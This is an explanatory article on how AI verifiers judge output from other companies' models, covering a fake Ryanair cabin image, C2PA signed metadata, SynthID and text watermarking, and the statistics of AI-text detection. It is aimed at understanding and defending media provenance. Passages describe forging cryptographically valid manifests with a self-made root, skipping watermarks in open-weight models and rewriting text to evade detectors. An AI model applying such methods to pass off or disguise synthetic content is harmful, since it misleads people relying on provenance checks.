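# When one AI model's output becomes evidence that another model judges

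## How one model's output reaches another model as evidence

People ask AI chatbots whether a photograph is genuine, whether a video matches its caption and whether a claim is true. Some of this material came from another AI model, often one built by a different company. So did some of the web pages the chatbot reads before it answers and some of the text it learned from. Google alone counts about a million requests a day to its media-checking features, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The *generator* is the AI model that made a picture, recording, text or citation, and the *verifier* is the AI system asked to judge it. The verifier's *evidence base* is everything it uses to judge it: the file it received, the pages it found and what it learned in training.

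On 10 July 2026, a window shattered on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany and injured a passenger, Ljubisa Karović. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show the cabin afterwards, with the whole window frame gone and broken glass over the seats. *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains why the picture was fake. Genuine photographs showed neither the missing frame nor the glass, the footwells and oxygen masks looked different, and the fake image's file held an invisible watermark (a hidden signal in the pixels) from OpenAI's tools.

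Shortly before publishing its fact-check, Full Fact asked several models a neutrally worded question about the picture. Grok (from xAI), ChatGPT (from OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from Google) all answered that it was real. When Full Fact asked again with the fact-check online, all three answered correctly. The picture hadn't changed, and the models very probably hadn't either, since developers rarely retrain a model from one week to the next. But the web now included the fact-check, and across the whole trial the corrected answers often cited Full Fact's own articles. This suggests that the models relied on what people had published about the picture and not on the picture alone. A chatbot can also change its answer by chance, but that explanation is less likely when three models change in the same way.

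OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. If so, a model may never have received the pixels that held the watermark, and may have had little evidence except the post and the news coverage of a real accident. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. By then the fact-checks were online, so we can't tell from the retest how Gemini would have answered without them.

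ChatGPT's error is the oddest of the three because the picture came from OpenAI's own tools. Two months before the accident, OpenAI had opened a public website for checking images for its marks, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) describes. But a chatbot can use such a checker only if its developer has connected the two and the file itself reaches the checker.

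### Three routes to the verifier

The most direct route is for a user to hand over a file or a link to a post that contains one, as happened with the Ryanair picture. A verifier that has the file can examine the pixels, any attached data and any hidden signal, if the copy is good enough. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for Gemini's checking feature, advises users to crop a screenshot tightly around the image and warns that many alterations can make a watermark undetectable. If the user provides only a link, the verifier may get just a caption and some comments.

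In *retrieval*, a verifier gathers evidence for itself. It runs a search, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The clearest case of one company's model using another's output this way involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which OpenAI's model used it as a source on the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. Anthropic's Claude has also used it, according to Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

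In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They were able to extract the text of 19,154 of the pages the chatbots cited, and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

Retrieval can also make a fake image seem credible by associating it with a genuine page. After an attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, an AI overview in Google Lens, an image search tool, described an AI-generated image of an injured man as a still from a BBC report. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) records that the overview linked to a BBC article about the attack. The attack and the article were real, but there was no evidence that the image came from either.

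Training data is the least visible route. Developers train models on very large collections of text and images, much of it from the web, and these collections can include unlabeled machine-made items. This is called *contamination*. A model that answers from what it learned in training usually can't identify the source, so nobody can check whether a person or another model wrote it.

Contamination also affects test data, where it distorts the two figures that matter most in judging a verifier. The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine items that the verifier wrongly calls AI-made, and the *miss rate* is the share of AI-made items that it fails to flag. To measure either, researchers need items whose origin they know. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-written news. Pangram classed 33 of them as human-written,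 a miss rate of 31%. That figure assumes that AI wrote all 105, which the two researchers thought reasonable but could not confirm. If people had written 15 of the 33, Pangram would have missed 18 of 90 AI-written articles, a miss rate of 20%.

### Marks, makers and truth

Someone who asks a chatbot "is this real?" may be asking whether the file carries a *mark* (a machine-readable sign of origin, such as a watermark or an attached signed record), whether AI made it, or whether the claim it supports is true. Chatbots and their users often confuse these questions, but answering one doesn't answer the other two.

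The first kind of evidence is a mark that a model leaves in its output. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. Part of the difficulty is the wording, since "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a real snapshot retouched with an AI tool. Text has the same problem. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a passage can carry Claude's mark when Claude only proofread or translated what a person wrote.

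The absence of a watermark is equally inconclusive. According to Rijo's summary of the instructions for Google's detector, a synthetic file can test negative because its generator doesn't use the watermark the detector looks for, or because heavy editing has removed the signal.

Knowing a file's *provenance* (where it came from and what people or software did to it since) does not establish what it shows either. In 2025 social media users shared a video of passengers screaming in a smoke-filled cabin as footage of the Air India flight that crashed after leaving Ahmedabad. Full Fact's *Video of smoke-filled cabin is from 2020 Ryanair incident* traced it to a flight from Bucharest five years earlier. A verifier that correctly reported "no sign of AI" would not have corrected viewers' belief that the video showed the Air India flight.

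An AI-made picture may illustrate something that happened, something that didn't, or something nobody has established. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an AI-made image of an elderly French couple whom rioters had supposedly robbed of their clothes, and described the incident itself as unconfirmed. Showing that the image is fake removes one piece of evidence for the robbery, but it doesn't prove that no robbery took place. The Ryanair accident was real, but one detail is still in dispute. Karović's wife and other witnesses say that the pressure drop pulled his head and shoulders out of the window. The airline's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, disputes this in the Associated Press' *Ryanair CEO disputes report that an injured passenger was partly sucked out* (2026). Analyzing the fake picture can't help decide who is right.

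Text that AI wrote can also be accurate. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) built a pool of web pages in which 67% were AI-written, in the style websites use to rank higher in search results. More than 80% of what the search returned was synthetic, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. They call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers draw on a narrower range of sources. If the same model wrote five pages that make the same statement, a verifier that finds them has much weaker evidence than five independent pages would provide.

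### Evidence that anyone can check, and evidence that depends on its history

Some evidence is equally good no matter who or what produced it. A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture is an especially clear example. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return several others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near a point. Where it isn't zero, the map can be reversed close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

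Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map is

F(x, y, z) = ( u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Its determinant is −2 at every point. Yet F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this. For the first point, *x* and *y* are zero and *u* is 1, so the formula reduces to (z, 0, 0), which is (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the other two points takes a few lines of fractions, and checking the determinant takes somewhat more algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls it "an extremely quick verification", even though a brute-force search looks highly unlikely to find the map.

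Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) went further in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They checked the whole argument with Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts only steps that follow by fixed logical rules. They used AI to help write the proof, but that doesn't make it less reliable, because Isabelle checks the steps in the same way whoever wrote them.

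Evidence of this kind helps only a verifier that checks it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. The reply fits what a model would have learned before July, and a few lines of arithmetic would have corrected it.

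A news photograph, by contrast, is evidence because light from a scene fell on a sensor at a certain place and time, and the pixels alone don't prove that this happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board released a photograph of the real Ryanair window in August, and people can rely on it because the agency vouches for it. If a generator had produced the same pixels, the image would be worthless as a record of the damage. Even the comparison that exposed the fake picture depended on other photographs whose history people accepted.

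Most written claims are harder to check than a formula but easier to check than a photograph. A reader can check a Grokipedia sentence about a company's owners against the company's filings, and then it no longer matters who wrote the sentence. A verifier that cites the sentence without checking it depends on the reliability of the model that wrote it.

When provenance matters and no mark has survived, the remaining option is *forensic detection*, which estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Pangram does this for text by looking for patterns in the wording, and an Nvidia tool does it for video by scoring each frame for statistical traces common in synthetic footage. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) had mixed results with the demonstration version of Nvidia's tool. Forensic tools aren't confined to one company's output, but they return only an estimate, and its reliability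 depends on the tool's false alarm and miss rates.

### Why it matters that the developers differ

Marks only partly remove this guesswork, because a verifier can usually read only the marks of its own developer. The Ryanair picture carried SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind invented and OpenAI also uses. According to Google, the Gemini app can currently recognise only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted the same technology. If so, its watermark check would find nothing in the picture. OpenAI likewise states that its detection tools are not designed to detect content from other companies' models. Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each run a detector for their own products.

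Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine thirteen companies that Indicator expected new Californian and European laws to cover. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that identified all the test images from its own generator.

Some checks extend beyond a company's own marks. Many companies share C2PA, an open standard for signed records that any of them can read. Gemini reads these records, but taking a screenshot can remove them. Google also runs a separate website, the SynthID Detector, which it opened to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. A person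 who suspected the Ryanair picture today could upload it there, but the terms forbid mass checking by software, so a rival's chatbot could not send its users' pictures there in bulk. OpenAI offers an interface that other companies' software can call, within usage limits, but it reports only OpenAI's marks.

Watermarks are harder to check in text. OpenAI has its own text watermark, called textGrain, while Anthropic uses a version of a Google DeepMind method. Both companies restrict their text detectors to approved organisations, so a chatbot that retrieves an article from the open web generally cannot find out whether a rival's model marked it. It must rely on forensic detection or what it can tell about the publisher.

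A developer may also hold records of what a user typed and what its model returned, which would answer many questions about origin directly. Other developers can't consult those records, and OpenAI notes that its marks contain no details about the user or the prompt. A verifier that reads a rival's mark can tell that the rival's tool probably processed the file, but not whether the user started from scratch or with a real photograph.

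## How signed metadata and watermarks work

Signed metadata is attached to a file and can hold plenty of detail, but it is easy to lose. A watermark is part of the content itself, so it usually stays with a copy, though it holds much less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for putting both on the company's images.

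### What a C2PA manifest contains

C2PA takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains the standard. The group calls the signed record a *manifest*, known publicly as Content Credentials. A manifest has three parts: a set of statements called *assertions*, a *claim* that ties them together, and a signature on the claim (C2PA, 2025).

When someone makes a picture with a generator that supports the standard, the generator's software first writes the assertions. Two are compulsory. One records what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, the *hard binding*, ties the manifest to that particular file. In an example of an AI-made picture from *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), the action is "created", the software is the image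 generator Stable Diffusion XL, and the source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the standard's label for AI output. Other assertions can describe *ingredients*, such as the photograph that someone edited, the clips in a longer video or the prompt.

The hard binding is a *hash*. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. The software writes the picture's hash into the manifest, and anyone can later recompute it and compare the two. The standard lets the hash skip some parts of a file, such as older kinds of metadata, so a match covers only the parts that were hashed.

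Next the software signs the claim with the signer's private key, the only key that can produce that signature. Anyone with the linked public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody alters an assertion after signing.

So far this shows only that the holder of some key signed. To identify the key's owner, the checking software reads a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to, say, OpenAI. Another authority may vouch for that one, and so on up to a *root*. The software then checks whether the root is on its *trust list*. Web browsers use the same system to recognise a bank's website. C2PA keeps its own trust list, open to certificate authorities that meet its requirements.

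Certificates expire, so the signer can get a time-stamp from a separate authority to prove that the manifest existed at that moment. Verification software then checks whether the certificate was in date at that time. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires, even if the file hasn't changed.

The standard began with media files, but version 2.3 also covers live video and plain text documents, according to C2PA.

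### What the check can report

A verifier that runs these checks gets one of four results:

- *Trusted*: every check succeeds, and the certificate leads to a root on the trust list.
- *Valid*: the signature fits, nobody has altered the manifest, and the certificate was in date and its issuer hadn't withdrawn it. The certificate needn't lead to anyone on the list.
- *Invalid*: at least one of the checks for a valid manifest failed.
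- *Not present*: the software found no manifest in the file or anywhere else it looked.

The specification has one more state, called "well-formed", for a manifest that follows the format but may fail the other checks. The C2PA software library documented on Docs.rs doesn't report this state separately.

The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can produce a valid manifest. Nemecek and colleagues created their own root and certificate with free software, and the resulting signatures were cryptographically sound. A verifier that required only "valid" would have to accept whatever name a forger put in a certificate. "Trusted" is stricter, but it depends on the verifier's trust list. C2PA requires checking software to include the group's own list, recommends letting users add other roots, and permits a private address book of signers the user knows. Two verifiers can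 therefore both follow the rules and report different results for the same file.

An invalid manifest doesn't prove that a file is fake. Saving a photograph in another format changes its bytes, so its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, even if the picture looks the same. The software may also have found the manifest of a different file, and C2PA acknowledges that a verifier can't tell from a mismatch which of these happened. If a verifier shows the contents of an invalid manifest, the specification requires it to warn users not to attribute them to the signer.

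Hard bindings often break because websites routinely recompress pictures. The standard also allows *soft bindings*, which identify the content rather than the exact bytes. One kind is a fingerprint, a short summary that stays much the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The other is a watermark that holds a reference to the manifest. Either can help a verifier find the original manifest in an online repository after a website has stripped it from the file. But a fingerprint can also match near-duplicates, according to the glossary in C2PA's *Content Credentials*. A soft match suggests where a picture came from but can't rule out that someone has since altered a detail.

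A "trusted" result and a matching hash show who signed and that the covered parts of the file haven't changed since. Neither check tests whether the assertions are true, and the C2PA specification leaves that judgement to whoever uses the file.

A verifier can still consider what the signer could have known. OpenAI can tell which pictures its own software generated, but the maker of a photo editor usually can't tell where a picture came from before the user opened it, so a manifest that records only an edit is no evidence about the original. The standard also doesn't require a signer to declare an AI origin, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, and a trusted manifest can omit it even when the pixels contain an AI watermark.

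*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The advice matters most for photographs offered as proof of an event, because the proof depends on the assertions in the signed metadata. It matters less when a company labels a picture as made by its AI, since the company has much less reason to lie about that.

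### Watermarks in images and audio

Image watermarks like SynthID use two neural networks trained together. The *encoder* very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. The *decoder* takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the mark is there. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

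Each training step starts with a picture *x*, from which the encoder *f* makes a marked copy *f*(*x*). The software applies a random everyday change *τ*, such as a crop or some compression, to the marked copy and to the original. The decoder *g* then scores both. Training adjusts the two networks to make this average as small as possible:

average of [ error( g(τ(f(x))), "marked" ) + error( g(τ(x)), "unmarked" ) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

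Here *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference the developers will accept. A larger *ε* makes the mark easier to detect after the copy has been altered, but also easier to see. Gowal and colleagues found automatic measures of visibility unreliable and relied heavily on human judges. In their internal tests, team members saw the two versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was for them to do little better than chance.

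The decoder produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the tool reports a mark. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the tool to miss more marks. Gowal and colleagues recommend setting it by running the decoder on a collection of unmarked pictures. Suppose there are 9,999 of these, and only four score at least as high as a picture a user has uploaded. Adding the uploaded picture to both counts gives 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the tool reports a mark whenever this figure is 0.1% or less, it will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked picture in a thousand, but only if the pictures people upload resemble those in the collection.

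The developers can do the same with a collection of marked pictures. If a score would be unsurprising in either collection, the tool can decline to answer, which is often the most accurate response to a badly degraded copy.

Some watermarks have no separate detection score. Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, hides a message of 256 bits (zeros and ones), and Nemecek and colleagues counted it as present when the decoder recovered at least 192 of them (75%) correctly. If each bit decoded from an unmarked picture were a fair coin toss, about 128 would match by chance. A result of 192 would be eight standard deviations above that average, so false alarms would almost never happen. But Gowal and colleagues point out that decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they prefer to measure the false alarm rate on real pictures.

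SynthID can also hold a message. The version that Google DeepMind offers to partners has room for 136 bits. A company that supplies the watermark to several customers needs the message to tell those customers apart. OpenAI's checker may use the message to distinguish OpenAI's pictures from others with SynthID, but OpenAI doesn't explain its method.

Google DeepMind chose to add the watermark after generation so that the same one would work for every model, including future ones. Because the encoder then receives only pixels, the watermark alone can't show whether an image is a retouched photograph or an invented scene.

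Developers can also improve a decoder at any time, as Google did after its detector flagged the five politicians' images, but they can't change the marks in pictures already circulating. Detectors therefore have to keep recognising old versions. Gowal and colleagues also describe leaving some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones, where a mark would be hard to hide.

Audio watermarking can use the same arrangement. An encoder changes the sound too slightly for people to hear, and a decoder scores a recording. Gowal and colleagues tested only images, but they expect their conclusions about deployment and attacks to apply to audio. Unlike a picture, which has to be finished first, audio can be marked while the software is still generating the rest of it. OpenAI warns that its checker may find nothing if a clip is too short or has been changed substantially.

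### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which changes only the draw and not the model, using a method called *tournament sampling*.

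In the simplest, single-round version, the software draws two candidate words. It uses a secret key and the few preceding words to give each word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. It then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random. Anyone who has the key can later work out the score of every word in a text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, because its author chose the words without regard to the scores, while marked text averages higher.

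How much more depends on *c*, the chance that both candidates are the same word. If they are, there is no contest and the score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winner averages 0.75. Putting the two cases together:

average score = 0.5 × c + 0.75 × (1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − c)

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.72 and "big" a probability of 0.28. Then *c* is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6. The average score is also 0.6, which is 0.1 above the average for unmarked text.

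An excess of 0.1 means little in one sentence, but it becomes stronger evidence as the text gets longer. The average score of an unmarked text of *n* words varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. For 200 words this is about 0.035, so if every choice were like the one between "large" and "big", the excess would be about 2.8 standard deviations. After 1,000 words it would be 6.3. Unmarked text would reach 2.8 by chance roughly once in 400 passages, and 6.3 less than once in a billion. Marked passages vary too, so a threshold of 2.8 would miss about half of the marked 200-word passages.

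Where only one word fits, as in a familiar quotation or a line of standard computer code, *c* is 1 and there is no signal. If *c* is 0.9, the excess falls to 0.025, and it takes 3,200 words to provide as much evidence as 200 did before. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

The watermark need not make the text worse, because the key favours "big" as often as "large". Without a watermark, the model writes "large" 72% of the time. With one, both candidates are "large" 52% of the time. They differ another 40% of the time, and the key picks "large" in half of those cases, so "large" still comes out 72% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found that the watermark preserved quality.

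The real system uses many rounds, each with its own set of scores. Three rounds need eight candidates, of which four win the first round, two the second and one the last. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. That would require more than a billion candidates for each word, so software can calculate how each round changes the probabilities instead of drawing every candidate.

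More rounds give the detector more scores to average, but each round adds less than the one before. In the example, if "large" gets the higher score in the first round, its probability rises from 0.72 to 0.92. If "big" does, the probability of "large" falls to 0.52, and if they tie, it stays the same. On average, the chance that the next two candidates are the same word rises from 0.60 to 0.64, so the second round has an excess of 0.09 instead of 0.1. Two rounds still raise a 200-word text from 2.8 standard deviations to about 3.8.

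*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) states the general result that, on average, a round always makes identical candidates more likely unless one word already has all the probability. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves a similar decline for every existing watermark that combines layers and keeps the model's probabilities intact on average. It also reports that weakening each layer makes the whole watermark easier to detect, because this leaves more of the model's uncertainty for later layers.

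A SynthID-Text watermark can be detected with only the text and the key, without the model. But the same key also produces the watermark, so a company that published it would let anyone imitate the mark. C2PA uses separate keys, so a signer can publish the one that checks signatures and keep the signing key secret. Sharing an image watermark decoder is also risky because it helps attackers test ways of removing or faking the mark. Companies therefore have a reason to keep watermark detectors on their own servers even when they want the public to use them.

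### Who marks what in late 2026

| Developer and content | Mark | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | C2PA since 2024, SynthID since May 2026 | Anyone, through OpenAI's checker; any C2PA software for the manifest |
| OpenAI, audio | SynthID since July 2026 | Anyone, through OpenAI's checker |
| OpenAI, text in the EU | textGrain since October 2026 | Approved organisations |
| Anthropic, text | Text watermark since August 2026 | Approved organisations |
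| Anthropic, supported files | C2PA | Anyone, through Anthropic's checker or other C2PA software |
| Google, images, audio and video | SynthID, announced for images in August 2023 | Anyone, through Gemini or the SynthID Detector |
| Google, Gemini text | SynthID-Text | Whoever has the key or access to a detector that uses it |
| Meta, images | C2PA and a watermark | Any C2PA software for the manifest; Meta's detector for its own products |
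| Open-weight models | Depends on who runs the model | Depends on the mark, if there is one |

A verifier needs to know when an OpenAI image was made, because older ones may have no watermark. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed C2PA metadata but no watermark for OpenAI's images. A screenshot of a picture made with ChatGPT that month probably has no OpenAI mark. The Ryanair fake was made after OpenAI adopted SynthID, so Full Fact could still find a signal in it. OpenAI's audio has the watermark but no C2PA manifest, so a verifier can learn that OpenAI's tools produced a recording but little else about its history.

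OpenAI announced its text marking for the EU only, whereas Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Claude attaches a C2PA manifest only when it creates a supported type of file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, so text that a user copies from a chat has only the watermark. Users cannot turn off the watermark, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

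Anthropic's list of supported models includes the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. It also includes six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), but their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes *temperature*, *top_k* or *top_p* from its default. *Temperature* controls how predictable the model's word choices are. *Top_k* limits the choice to the *k* most likely words, and *top_p* limits it to the most likely words that together reach a given probability.

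Anthropic gives no reason for the reservation, but the arithmetic above suggests one. If a developer sets top_k to 1, both candidates are always the same word and the watermark disappears. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list has no such reservation for the newer models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, EU law gave companies until 2 December to make older models comply.

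Published accounts of Claude's text watermark disagree. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* describes it as a version of SynthID. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes a method in which a key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and the software makes green ones slightly more likely. Anthropic has promised more technical guidance. With either method, a verifier at another company can't measure the watermark without the key.

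Google marks all the images its AI generates, according to Gowal and colleagues, and most of its AI-generated text, audio and video, according to Information Age. InfoQ reports that Meta combines C2PA metadata with an image watermark in its consumer products.

The largest gap is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for users to run on their own computers. A text watermark changes how the software picks words, and an image watermark is often added in a separate step at the end, so whoever runs the model can skip either. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL before generating 500 test images, so that the images would contain only the mark they added themselves.

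Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so a company that runs an open-weight model could use it voluntarily. But the company would choose its own key, and other companies' verifiers couldn't detect the watermark unless the company shared that key or offered a detector.

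## What a detection result can prove in theory

Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one, because some generators leave no mark and a verifier can't read every mark that others leave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference is.

### Finding a mark and finding none

This example uses invented numbers. People send a checking tool 10,000 pictures, of which 3,000 are AI-made. Of those, 40% originally carried a mark that the tool can read, and 70% of these marks survived sharing. The tool detects 95% of the surviving marks, and its false alarm rate is 0.1%.

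The tool flags 3,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 798 of the AI-made pictures and 7 of the 7,000 genuine ones, so a "detected" result raises the probability that a picture is AI-made from 30% to 99%. Of the 9,195 pictures it doesn't flag, 2,202 are AI-made, so a "not detected" result lowers that probability only to 24%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting pictures:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of this result for an AI-made picture ÷ chance of this result for a genuine one)

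The odds before the check are 30 to 70. For "detected", the ratio in brackets is 26.6% ÷ 0.1%, or 266. For "not detected", it is 73.4% ÷ 99.9%, or about 0.73. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so "not detected" shifts them only a little.

A more sensitive detector would barely help. Of the 2,202 AI-made pictures the detector did not flag, 1,800 never had a readable mark, 360 lost theirs when they were shared, and the detector missed only 42 that still had one. Even if it had caught those 42, a picture with a "not detected" result would still have about a 24% chance of being AI-made.

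The 99% allows only for cases in which the tool reports a mark that isn't there. A genuine photograph can also carry a real mark, if someone retouched it with an AI tool or planted the mark on purpose. Suppose the tool flags a further 2% of genuine photographs for this reason. It then flags 147 of them instead of 7, and the probability that AI invented a flagged picture falls to 84%. The tool has read all the extra marks correctly, but a real mark doesn't prove that AI invented the picture.

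The starting probability matters too. A newsroom might check pictures from its own photographers, of which perhaps 1% are AI-made. A picture marked "detected" would then have a 73% chance of being AI-made at the original false alarm rate, but only an 11% chance with the extra 2%.

### When two verifiers agree

A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another. Suppose each gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability *p* = 0.3. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But if both tend to fail on the same items, this happens more often. The correlation *r* compares the excess with the largest excess possible. Both can be wrong at most *p* of the time, so the largest excess is p − p², or p(1 − p), and

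chance that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With *r* = 0.6 this is 0.09 + 0.126, or about 22%.

The user can see that the two chatbots agree, but not whether they are wrong. Both are right 62% of the time and both are wrong 22% of the time, so an answer they share is wrong in about 26% of cases. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong in 16%. Agreement from a second chatbot therefore reduces the risk of error only from 30%, the risk with one chatbot, to 26%.

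Verifiers from different companies can still make correlated errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all classified the Ryanair picture as real. Two chatbots that retrieved the same page, or were trained on it, are partly repeating one source. A watermark check and a comparison with other photographs of the cabin are likely to fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

### Telling AI text apart without a mark

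A forensic text detector has to rely on differences between how people and models write. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the size of those differences limits how well any detector can perform.

Their measure is the *total variation distance*, or TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if people and the model write exactly alike, and 1 if no text could come from both. A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. It can therefore flag a larger share of AI text than of human text, but the gap can't exceed TV. It follows that

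false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

A university that wants to catch 90% of AI-written essays and accuse at most 1% of honest students needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 between the distributions of AI-written and student-written essays. At a TV of 0.2, a detector with the same false alarm rate would miss at least 79% of AI-written essays.

The pessimistic conclusion that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with small models trained on artificial text, where they could calculate total variation distance (TV) exactly, and with four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. TV fell as the models grew. But to make the GPT-2 calculation possible, they merged the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can lower the measured distance but not raise it, so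 the true distances may be much larger. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, not just to imitate human prose, so a better chatbot won't necessarily write more like a person.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences become detectable with enough samples. If a person and a model differ only in that a certain phrase appears in 45% of the person's posts and 55% of the model's, TV is 0.1. One post is then almost worthless as evidence, because a detector's two error rates add up to at least 90%. In 400 independent posts, the phrase would appear about 180 times if the person wrote them and 220 times if the model did, so a detector with a threshold of 200 would be wrong about 2% of the time. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so a difference a tenth as large would take about 40,000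 posts.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) discusses both results. They don't contradict each other, because the impossibility result doesn't account for how many texts the detector has or how long they are. Someone investigating a suspected bot account may have hundreds of posts, but a chatbot that retrieves one short article can't get 400 more by the same author. The calculation also assumes that all the texts come from one source, which isn't true if a person writes half of an account's posts and a chatbot writes the rest.

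Human writing also varies from one writer to another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) concludes that a detector with only one text to judge must trade false alarms against misses wherever students' writing overlaps with AI output. An average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 honest students, its false alarm rate is 1%. But if all ten belong to a group of 50 whose style resembles a chatbot's, the rate for that group is 20%.

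The argument from many samples also assumes that the model's style does not change. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting moves machine text towards a human style.

### How far a watermark can be trusted

A watermark gets around the limit that total variation distance (TV) sets on detection by deliberately making marked text differ from human text, so the TV between them can be close to 1. This works only as long as the watermark remains in the text.

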